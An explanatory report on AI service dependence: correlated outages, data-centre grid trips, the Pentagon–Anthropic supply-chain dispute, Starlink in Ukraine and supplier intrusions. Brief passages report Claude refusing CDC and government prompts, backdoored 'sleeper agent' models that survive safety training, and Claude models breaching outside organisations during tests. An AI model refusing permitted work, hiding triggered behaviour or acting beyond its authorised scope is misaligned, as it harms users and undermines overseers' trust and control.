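The Claude and Grok outages may well have had the same cause. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, apologised to unnamed "compute partners" affected by the Memphis outage. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reports that Anthropic agreed in May to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, one of the group's data centres. Anthropic's later stock-market filing, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, puts its commitments to SpaceXAI at up to $120.5 billion. So the two competing developers share a host, but Anthropic did not say whose infrastructure had failed, and it also rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Xinhua found no public confirmation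 of a common cause.

The evidence of a link to ChatGPT is weaker. Some users suggested that people shut out of Grok and Claude had overloaded it, but OpenAI blamed a routing error. AWS, Cloudflare and Microsoft's cloud reported no major incident at the time.

If ChatGPT and claude.ai outages were independent, Notebookcheck's availability figures imply that both services would be down at once for about 11 minutes a year. On that morning they overlapped for at least 34 minutes, which weakens the case for coincidence. Still, outages are often partial and may cluster in busy working hours, so some overlap is likely even if the services share no infrastructure. People also notice the mornings when several services fail and forget the ones when only one does.

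Downdetector also recorded a rise in complaints about Google's Gemini. International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* says that Google never confirmed a general outage, only a fault with newly created access keys. It also reports that Cursor, a coding tool that uses several developers' models, blamed its problems on Grok and Claude. Buying from many developers did not protect Cursor, and whether the failures shared a cause hardly matters to a customer in that position.

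### The outages of 11–17 November 2026

In one week of November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), reported that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage.

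The outages could still be indirectly connected, because organisations are hurrying to repair software flaws that AI has found, and hurried repairs can cause failures. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such work. Nobody has established that the other outages had the same cause, but if they did, organisations with no shared equipment could have failed in the same week because they were responding to the same discoveries.

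### The electricity loop

Data centres and the grid depend on each other. Data centres have already disturbed the grid several times, but little evidence suggests that any grid would stop today without AI.

At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia, home to the cluster of data centres that includes AWS's troubled region. The line's switches automatically reconnected it in case the fault had cleared, as faults often do. They tried three times at each end, and every attempt caused another short circuit. As a result, the local voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, falling to 25–40% of normal for 42 to 66 milliseconds each time.

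Demand then fell by about 1,500 megawatts (MW). The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, found that the entire drop came from data centres, as it reported in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. The data centres' own protective equipment had moved them to backup power, and the utility had not disconnected any of them. Backup systems that use batteries usually return to the grid within moments, but those that use a flywheel and a diesel engine typically have to be switched back manually.

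Most of the lasting loss came instead from the way data centres respond to repeated voltage dips. Many count the dips, typically treat three within a minute as a sign of serious trouble, and stay on backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. The first three dips came within 16 seconds. At the third, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid, and it did not return for hours. The utility's switches and the data centres' counters each worked as their owners intended, but together they caused the loss.

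Grid operators have long planned for the sudden loss of a power station, but losing this much demand at once was new. When demand disappears, generators briefly produce too much power, and frequency and voltage rise. Neither reached a dangerous level that evening, though operators had to disconnect equipment that was holding the voltage up. NERC was concerned that data centres were growing quickly and that a large block of demand returning at once could cause a second disturbance.

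Shalin Savalia, an AWS engineer writing in a personal capacity in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, explains that so many sites reacted together because companies had copied the same designs from campus to campus. The sites therefore tripped under the same conditions. In the beta-factor model, the shared design gives them a high b. Each setting was reasonable on its own, since switching to batteries costs a data centre almost nothing and losing a rack of computers costs a great deal, but the resulting risk falls on everyone else connected to the grid.

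A larger incident of this kind occurred on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, which operates the grid across 13 states and Washington, DC, a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia failed and data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The sudden drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused a second group drawing 1,099 MW to disconnect. The second wave is more worrying because the first one caused it. PJM puts the combined loss at about 3,800 MW, nearly 4% of the demand on its system. It restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes; the limit is 30. It reported no significant effect on reliability. A similar loss of about 1,500 MW had occurred in February 2025.

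A long blackout would, in turn, leave data centres dependent on diesel deliveries. If the engineer in the first section needed an AI assistant to plan the restoration of power, and the assistant ran in the blacked-out area, restoring power would depend on the assistant, and the assistant would depend on restored power. Running the assistant in another region would avoid this, provided the telephone and data lines still worked. A restoration plan that people can follow without the assistant would also avoid it.

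Regulators have moved from advice towards rules. In September 2025 NERC issued a Level 2 alert, which makes recommendations, and concluded from the replies that companies generally lacked adequate procedures, according to its *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). That document is a Level 3 alert, the highest grade. Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* describes it as only the third in NERC's 58-year history. The alert set out seven "essential actions" and required answers to 33 questions by 3 August 2026, but Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers From Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) notes that companies face no penalty for not taking the actions.

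On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to write binding reliability standards for data centres. The first standards, and rules requiring large data centres to register with NERC, are due by 31 December 2026 (National Law Review, *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers*, 2026). The draft standards passed NERC's final ballot in October. They would cover sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). In November, NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

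The first standards will not settle how large a dip a data centre must tolerate without disconnecting from the grid, which is the central problem. PJM expects NERC's requirements for this in 2027, and Texas has had its own since 1 August 2026. Savalia supports such rules but warns that they will let disturbances reach further into the buildings, and that some existing sites cannot meet them without new equipment.

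## Who can cut off or change a model in use

Most of the failures described so far were accidents. A model can also stop working, change, or refuse a task because somebody decided that it should, and the customer may have no say.

### Four powers over a model

Anyone who runs a critical service on a model needs to know who can stop or change the model, who can see the work it does, and what can make it refuse a task. The answers depend mostly on how the model is supplied.

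| Power | Hosted model | Dedicated region | Customer-held model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop it | Developer, host or integrator, at once | Host at once; developer as far as the contract allows | Customer; the developer can only withhold the next version |
| Change it | Developer, sometimes without notice | Host installs what the developer supplies, often after the customer's tests | Customer |
| See its use | Developer and host | Host, and the developer if the contract allows | Customer |
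| Refuse a task | Trained-in refusals, live filters and account rules | Trained-in refusals, plus any filters the contract allows | Trained-in refusals, until the customer retrains the model |

The developer of a hosted model can cut off a customer by cancelling one API key. If the key belongs to an integrator, all of that integrator's clients lose the model at once. Developers also retire old versions, often on a few months' notice.

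The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what restricts the use of Claude, Anthropic's model. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways. On the commercial version, automatic safeguards also watch for harmful activity and sometimes intervene. A usage policy forbids certain uses by contract, even if the model would comply. Only the trained behavior stays with the weights when they are moved to another system. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public-health agency, was using the commercial version, and Claude refused some of its prompts, presumably because questions about disease look much the same whoever asks them. Anthropic and its partners then adjusted the service to suit the agency's work.

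A customer that keeps the servers does not necessarily control the software running on them. On 27 November 2026 Poland signed a five-year deal, worth about $300 million, for the Maven Smart System, battlefield-analysis software from the American company Palantir. Poland's defence minister said that all the servers and data would stay with the Polish armed forces. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* points out that this leaves open who updates the software and what Poland would do if it wanted to leave in the third year.

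The table omits governments because their power doesn't depend on how a model is supplied. A government can order its own agencies to stop using a model, and it can often order a supplier to stop selling one.

### Answers that arrive on time and get worse

Customers notice when a model stops but may not notice when it changes. Shelby uses the term silent degradation for a model that keeps answering on time and in the expected format while its answers get worse. This can happen because the customer's circumstances have drifted away from the model's training data or because a supplier has changed the model. Shelby's example is a lender that gradually moves into a new group of customers. Its model still scores every application on time, but the scores fit the new applicants less and less well. This would not count as an incident under a rule based on hours of downtime.

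A supplier's update can have the same effect overnight. Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), asked two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 to tell prime numbers from composite ones. The March 2023 version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%. They traced part of the drop to the June version's weaker response to prompts asking it to reason step by step. A prompt that a customer had tested in March could therefore fail in June, even if the model had lost no underlying ability.

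A model's behavior can change even when a customer fixes the version, because the software that runs the weights can change too. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made some of Claude's answers worse while the service stayed up. One fault sent requests to servers set up for a different kind of request. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how the company balanced its traffic. Anthropic wrote afterwards that its own evaluations had not captured the problem users were reporting.

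A customer can look for silent degradation by checking a sample of answers, but small samples are slow to reveal it. Suppose the grid engineer's assistant is right 95% of the time and an update lowers that to 90%. Staff would have to check about 220 answers to have a nine-in-ten chance of noticing, if they accept a one-in-twenty risk of a false alarm. At ten checks a day, that takes about three weeks, during which an assistant that gives 300 answers a day would produce about 330 more wrong answers than before the update. Shelby recommends monitoring the inputs as well as the outputs, and deciding in advance how much error counts as a failure of the service, since staff can otherwise argue indefinitely about whether anything has gone wrong.

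### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A refusal is at least visible. In 2026 the possibility of one led the US government to exclude Anthropic, a major AI developer, from its military supply chain. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security users, through Anthropic's partner companies. According to the National Law Review, Anthropic was the first leading developer to put models on classified government networks. In July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

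The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the department insisted on a new term that would let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up its other restrictions but refused to drop those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote to the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such warfare. The company also believed that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

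The department argued that the law already limits what soldiers may do and that a supplier should not add its own limits. Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who later filed a brief supporting the government, describes the practical concern as the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a mission-critical vendor keeps control over lawful military uses.

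Two incidents added to that worry. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that at a December meeting Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. That would have made a phone call to a supplier a step in a military decision. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in an overseas operation. Media reports in the court record, mentioned in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use, and nobody produced evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop it.

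On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term. He said that if it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats seem inconsistent, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

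The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for heavy users such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. Formal determinations under two laws followed on 3 March. Two days later the department's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days.

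Civilian agencies moved faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury removed it within a week. On 2 March, after the order, the health department told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The agency responsible for nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports that OpenAI meanwhile announced an agreement to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified network.

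The six months are a rough measure of how hard the model was to replace. The department had a willing replacement supplier and more money than any other customer, yet it required a company it had declared a security threat to keep serving it for up to half a year. Anthropic pointed out the contradiction in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Some of the six months presumably went on contracts and approvals, so the technical switch may have needed less time, but a hospital or a utility would have to get through those too.

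### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

Michael justified the designation in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic might disable the model or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might drift as the company introduced new data.

Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no "kill switch" and could not see how the Pentagon used its models, as Axios' *Anthropic* reports. The California court received a fuller explanation, which the government did not rebut. Once Anthropic hands a finished model to the department or its main contractor, it cannot open, alter or shut down the model, or read the prompts. The model does not learn or drift by itself. Claude Gov includes a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. To update the model, Anthropic has to train a new one,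 which the department and the cloud companies test before installation. Claude Gov was therefore closer to the last column of the table than to the first, even though it ran on other companies' platforms.

The government's case changed in response. On 17 March Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from updates. In the appeals court, the government also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

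The remaining argument was that Anthropic builds restrictions into its models before delivery. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the court's finding that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The judges worried that a critical defence system might fail to engage because of a limit Anthropic had trained into the model.

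Each side is partly right. Anthropic cannot reach the department's copy of a model after delivery, so the fear of a shutdown in mid-battle had no technical basis for these models. But whoever trains a model decides what it tends to refuse, and those tendencies come with the customer's copy. Testing catches them only on the tasks that testers think to try. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave when given a particular cue, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A supplier that tried to hide something in a model might therefore well succeed.

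Other developers' models pose the same problem, however. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Replacing Anthropic with OpenAI leaves the department just as dependent on a developer's training. Holding a copy of a model protects a customer only for a time. The copy keeps working, but its capabilities fall behind those of newer models, and the developer sets the terms for supplying the next version.

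### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the government's orders on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined on 8 April to suspend the designation before it. The appeals court weighed a contained financial loss to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during the U.S. war with Iran, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

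Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August. The law at issue, section 3252 of the US code on the armed forces, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national-security system. She held that Congress had aimed it at covert acts, and that it doesn't cover a supplier who openly insists on contract terms. She also found that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for the ban on contractors' dealings with the company. Lin gave weight to an e-mail Michael sent Amodei the day after the designation, describing the two sides as "very close" to a deal. Her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

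The D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The opinion concerns the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers "any person" and ends its list of harmful acts with "or otherwise manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a company can manipulate a product without a bad motive, and that Anthropic manipulated how Claude functions by training it to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions". The majority also accepted that the department could stop using Claude entirely instead of reviewing its use system by system.

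The rulings are compatible in how they interpret the two laws, and the appeals judges wrote that they did not dispute Lin's reading of the one in her case. The judges disagree about why the department acted. Lin found that it was retaliating for Anthropic's public statements, while Katsas found that it was responding to a refused contract term and noted that it had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of similar advocacy. Hegseth's post of 27 February supports both explanations, since he attacked the company's "ideology" in it and demanded unrestricted access to its models.

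Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the department's action "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*). She read "manipulate" in light of the neighboring words "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so limited it to subversive or deceptive acts. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat" (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

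The National Law Review also reads the legal test as broad. Under its reading, a software company could count as a risk because it can cut off a customer for not paying, or because it sends out updates. That description fits almost every supplier of a hosted service, so the test excludes hardly any of them and the secretary largely decides which supplier to remove.

Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that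 the full court would probably take the case, but based this on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour.

Also on 20 November, Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk and that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities" (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He added that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development, but RedState's account of the ruling includes it among the uses Anthropic allows.

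The exclusion is still in force for contractors. It covers Anthropic products they use to perform a federal contract, and the National Law Review's lawyers ask whether that includes an accounting tool built on Claude or company-wide software that includes Claude. As the first section described, many firms do not know where they depend on a given model, and some may drop Anthropic entirely because that is easier than finding out.

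### Needing a model from an excluded supplier

On 7 April, the day before the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which would provide its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations for defensive security work. The model is unusually good at finding software flaws. Axios reports that agency heads hurried to work out how to protect their systems with it. At the time, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic endangered national security. According to press reports in the California record, the White House budget office drew up rules for agencies' use of Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying it. Anthropic gave national-security customers free resources for this work.

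Lin took these talks as further evidence that officials did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur. Michael answered in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it was particularly good at finding and repairing vulnerabilities. The two positions are easier to reconcile than Lin allowed. An engineer can check a reported software flaw before acting on it, and a refusal causes some delay, but a commander in combat may have no time to check anything.

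Still, the episode shows a dependence that ordinary procurement doesn't deal with. A customer can plan to replace a widely sold model with a similar one from another developer, but a model restricted because it is dangerous may have no equivalent on sale, and its developer chooses who gets access. An agency that relies on such a model to find weaknesses in its own systems before attackers do has little leverage if it loses access. Its only easy fallback is to return to slower tools, while attackers may be getting faster ones.

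### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's military has a longer record of depending on a commercial network. In the war, its forces communicate and fly drones through Starlink, a satellite internet service. The American company SpaceX owns and runs Starlink, so it is both supplier and host.

In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the order, that SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, had told an engineer to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine in late September 2022, including areas near Kherson where Ukrainian troops were advancing. According to the report, at least a hundred terminals lost service, drones lost their links, artillery units struggled to aim, and an attempt to encircle Russian forces at Beryslav stalled. One of Reuters' sources said that Musk feared Russian nuclear retaliation. SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate, and Musk has said that he would never turn off Ukraine's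 terminals. In a separate and better-documented case from the same month, Musk declined a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea, where Ukraine did not have it, for an attack on the Russian fleet.

On 24 July 2025 Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours. SpaceX blamed internal software that runs its core network. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces, Robert Brovdi, said the service was down along the entire front and units had flown combat missions without video. For those units, the outage had much the same effect as a deliberate cut, and they had no immediate way to tell whether it was one.

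In early 2026, SpaceX deliberately put controls on its satellite internet service in Ukraine, with Ukraine's support, because Russian forces had obtained terminals and were mounting some on drones. It first restricted terminals that moved above a certain speed, and then worked with Ukraine's defence ministry to limit service in the country to terminals on an approved list. Russian units lost their connections. According to an adviser to the defence minister, so did some Ukrainian units that had not registered privately bought terminals in time. The list made the service safer for Ukraine, and it also gave SpaceX and the ministry a more precise way to switch off any single user.

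Governments can also cut off a service that its supplier is willing to provide. In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to a government programme that distributes commercial satellite images. Maxar, which takes many of the images, confirmed the suspension.

No one party could have guaranteed Ukraine's service on its own. The Pentagon had been paying for Starlink in Ukraine since 2023, but its contract did not prevent the 2025 software failure. SpaceX could promise never to cut coverage, but it could not control what the US government decided. Ukraine could decide which terminals belonged on the list, and needed SpaceX to enforce it.

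The same holds for Claude at the Pentagon. Anthropic offered to help the department move to another supplier, but it could not keep its model in use against a presidential order. The department could remove Claude, but it could not get a version without the two restrictions unless Anthropic agreed or the government invoked the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to do but did not. A fault at a company hosting Claude Gov could also have stopped it at any time during the dispute, whatever the two sides had agreed.

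## How an intrusion crosses from one party to another

An intruder who takes over a supplier's account gains whatever powers the supplier had. Someone who breaks into the grid engineer's integrator, for instance, gets the administrator accounts that its technicians use at every client. Even if the grid operator runs its own defences well, its systems will admit the intruder as a trusted technician.

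### Routes between organisations

Many suppliers hold standing credentials, meaning passwords, keys or tokens that stay valid until someone cancels them. These credentials let a supplier's software work at night without anyone logging in. A thief who copies one can do whatever the supplier could with it, and the activity may look routine in the customer's logs.

Connectors, which let one service read or change data in another, usually depend on such credentials. The engineer's assistant needs one to fetch maintenance records. The maker of a popular connector may therefore keep credentials for all its customers in one place, and the data those credentials give access to often includes passwords for other services.

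Many customers automatically install software updates from their suppliers. An intruder who can alter an update, or send commands through the channel a supplier uses to manage its customers' equipment, can reach all of that equipment at once.

The other routes depend on physical sharing. Hosts often run several customers' programs on one server and its graphics processors, the chips that AI models run on, and rely on software to keep the programs apart. A flaw in that software may give one customer access to another's data. In a shared building, other tenants' staff and contractors work close to the customer's machines. These routes expose only organisations that share the server or building, whereas one stolen set of credentials can expose hundreds of organisations on several continents.

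### The attack on Viasat's modems

An attack on a satellite network shows how customers who are not the target can be harmed. Viasat, an American company, sells internet access through a satellite called KA-SAT. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, an intruder got in through a misconfigured remote-access device and reached the network staff use to manage customers' modems. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that the intruder then sent genuine management commands to many home modems at once. The commands overwrote data the modems needed to connect.

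The first signs of trouble came just after 03:00 UTC, and from about 04:15 large numbers of modems across Europe dropped off Viasat's network within 45 minutes. The attack disabled most of the active modems in Ukraine, affecting several thousand customers there, and tens of thousands more customers lost service elsewhere in Europe. A factory reset could revive the modems, but shipping new ones was often quicker, and Viasat had sent out nearly 30,000 by 30 March. Viasat sells through distributors, who had to work out which users needed a replacement.

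On 10 May 2022, the European Union, the United States and Britain blamed Russia for the hack of Viasat, according to Wikipedia's *Viasat hack*. The British government believed that Ukraine's military was the main target. In Germany, technicians could no longer remotely monitor or adjust about 5,800 Enercon wind turbines, which kept generating power on automatic settings.

The turbines' owners had no part in the war, but their equipment was exposed because the network that managed their modems also managed modems in Ukraine. It is not publicly known whether the attackers could have confined the damage to Ukraine, or tried to. Ukraine's armed forces, the intended victim, may have suffered less than some bystanders. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber-security official, later told the journalist Kim Zetter that the armed forces had relied mainly on landlines and kept the satellite links as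 a backup.

Viasat's government customers used the same satellite but lost nothing. Viasat managed their service directly, while a subsidiary of Eutelsat, Viasat's former partner, still ran the consumer part under a transition agreement. Customers' risk therefore depended on which network managed their modems, which few wind-farm owners could have known. Aerospace America reports that a Johns Hopkins University laboratory and Ruben Santamarta, a researcher who examined one of the attacked modems, agree with Viasat's account of how the intruder got in.

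### Tokens stolen from a chatbot maker

In August 2025 a theft from Salesloft, a small AI supplier, affected hundreds of organisations. Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Drift uses an access token to send what it learns to each company's customer database, which is often run by the software company Salesforce.

According to the investigation summarised in Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intrusion began on 22 March. The intruder spent months in Salesloft's code repository, then got into Drift's cloud account and took the customers' tokens. From 8 to 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce databases, then searched the data for more passwords and keys, according to Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin et al., 2025). Salesforce's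 own platform had no flaw.

Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* quotes Larsen as saying that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected, a figure that includes some that may have lost nothing. The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 that had publicly confirmed by September that they were affected, which leaves out those that did not disclose it.

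The suppliers learned of the theft before their customers did. On 20 August, two days after the last known theft from a Salesforce database, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce. Salesloft asked customers to reconnect but did not tell them the tokens had been stolen, according to Krebs on Security (2025). It also said at first that only customers who had linked Drift to Salesforce were exposed. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* notes that this was wrong. The intruder had also taken tokens for Slack, Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds, and OpenAI.

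Cloudflare, the filtering company, was one of the victims. On 17 August the intruder copied the text of its customer-support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare learned of this only on 23 August, when Salesforce and Salesloft told it (Cloudflare, 2025). Customers had pasted passwords and keys into some of the support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 working tokens for its own services in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse. The affected customers, many of whom had probably never dealt with Salesloft, learned of the theft on 2 September.

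Containing the theft also interrupted service. Salesforce disconnected both Drift and Salesloft's main product, although investigators found no evidence of data theft in the main product. Salesloft took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September. This was a nuisance for sales teams, but a control room whose assistant depended on a similar connector would have lost the assistant for 11 days unless it had a fallback.

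### A flaw in the software between customers

In July 2025 the cloud-security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, software that lets programs in separate compartments of a server use its Nvidia chips. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* rates the flaw 9.0 out of 10 for severity because a hostile program in one compartment could take control of the whole server. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Wiz found the flaw in 37% of cloud environments and warned that an attacker could steal or alter the data and models of other customers on the same hardware.

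Researchers found this flaw, Nvidia released corrected versions, and no intrusion through it is known. The 37% figure also overstates how many customers are exposed to strangers, since some of those environments probably run on machines that only one organisation uses. But competing hosts run the same toolkit, so a hospital that splits its work between two of them to limit the damage from a break-in could be open to the same attack at both.

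### Reaching a developer through its suppliers

An intrusion can also reach an AI developer through its suppliers. Anthropic at first gave only about 40 companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, its model for finding software flaws. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat gained access on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the model. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's practices that had leaked from Mercor, a company that helps train AI models. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, the Mercor leak began with LiteLLM, an open-source tool that someone outside the group had compromised.

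CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems, and said it had found no sign of a breach beyond them. Anthropic's statement came a day after Bloomberg's story, so the public learned of the matter from journalists, two weeks after the access reportedly began. According to Bloomberg, the group still had access at that point and was not using the model for attacks. David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also thought China probably had the model already, but this was a guess.

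Anthropic confirmed an intrusion in October 2026. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* describes how Cathedral, a start-up in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, got in through other companies' business software. Its human researchers had failed for several days before its AI agents succeeded in under 12 hours. Cathedral gained access to some sales, personnel and IT systems, and to contact details and basic account records of certain customers and partners, but not to source code or model weights. Anthropic did not say how many customers this involved. It said its monitoring had flagged part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done.

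Intrusions can also cross from one party to another through testing companies. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) describes how an error involving one such company, Irregular, let Claude models into three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that incidents at OpenAI and Meta involved the same company.

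### Partnerships with nuclear-weapons laboratories

Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three national laboratories that look after America's nuclear weapons, now work with AI developers. Jacob Wentz examines the risks in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Weapons systems run on closed networks, but much of the research around them uses data stores, computing clusters and cloud tools with looser controls. Every company or cloud service that joins this work gives attackers another place to break in, and those who find a laboratory too well defended will try a partner instead. Wentz points out that Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, already uses stolen keys and cloud accounts to reach valuable data.

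Partnerships also make an intrusion more dangerous. A thief looking for an AI company's model could come across information related to nuclear weapons, and officials might mistake commercial spying for preparation to attack the nuclear arsenal and retaliate. Wentz accepts that this risk could deter some thieves.

Supporters expect large benefits in return. The laboratories hold decades of scientific data, and their supercomputers can simulate nuclear reactions and ageing materials in detail available nowhere else. These data and simulations would help developers who are running short of good training data. Congress has given the Department of Energy $150 million for joint work on models. The laboratories hope that AI will find faults in the nuclear stockpile early and detect intrusions as they happen. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer, and Sandia is developing AI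 tools to detect threats and support decisions in nuclear command and control.

Wentz supports these benefits with a list of projects but no measured results. The evidence for the danger is also indirect, since no publicly known intrusion has passed from an AI developer to a weapons laboratory. But the Drift theft spread in much the way Wentz fears. A laboratory's exposure depends on the arrangement. A copy of a model on its own supercomputer needs few outside links, while the proposed American Science Cloud, which would share the laboratories' data with universities and industry, would need many.

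### Rivals in one data centre

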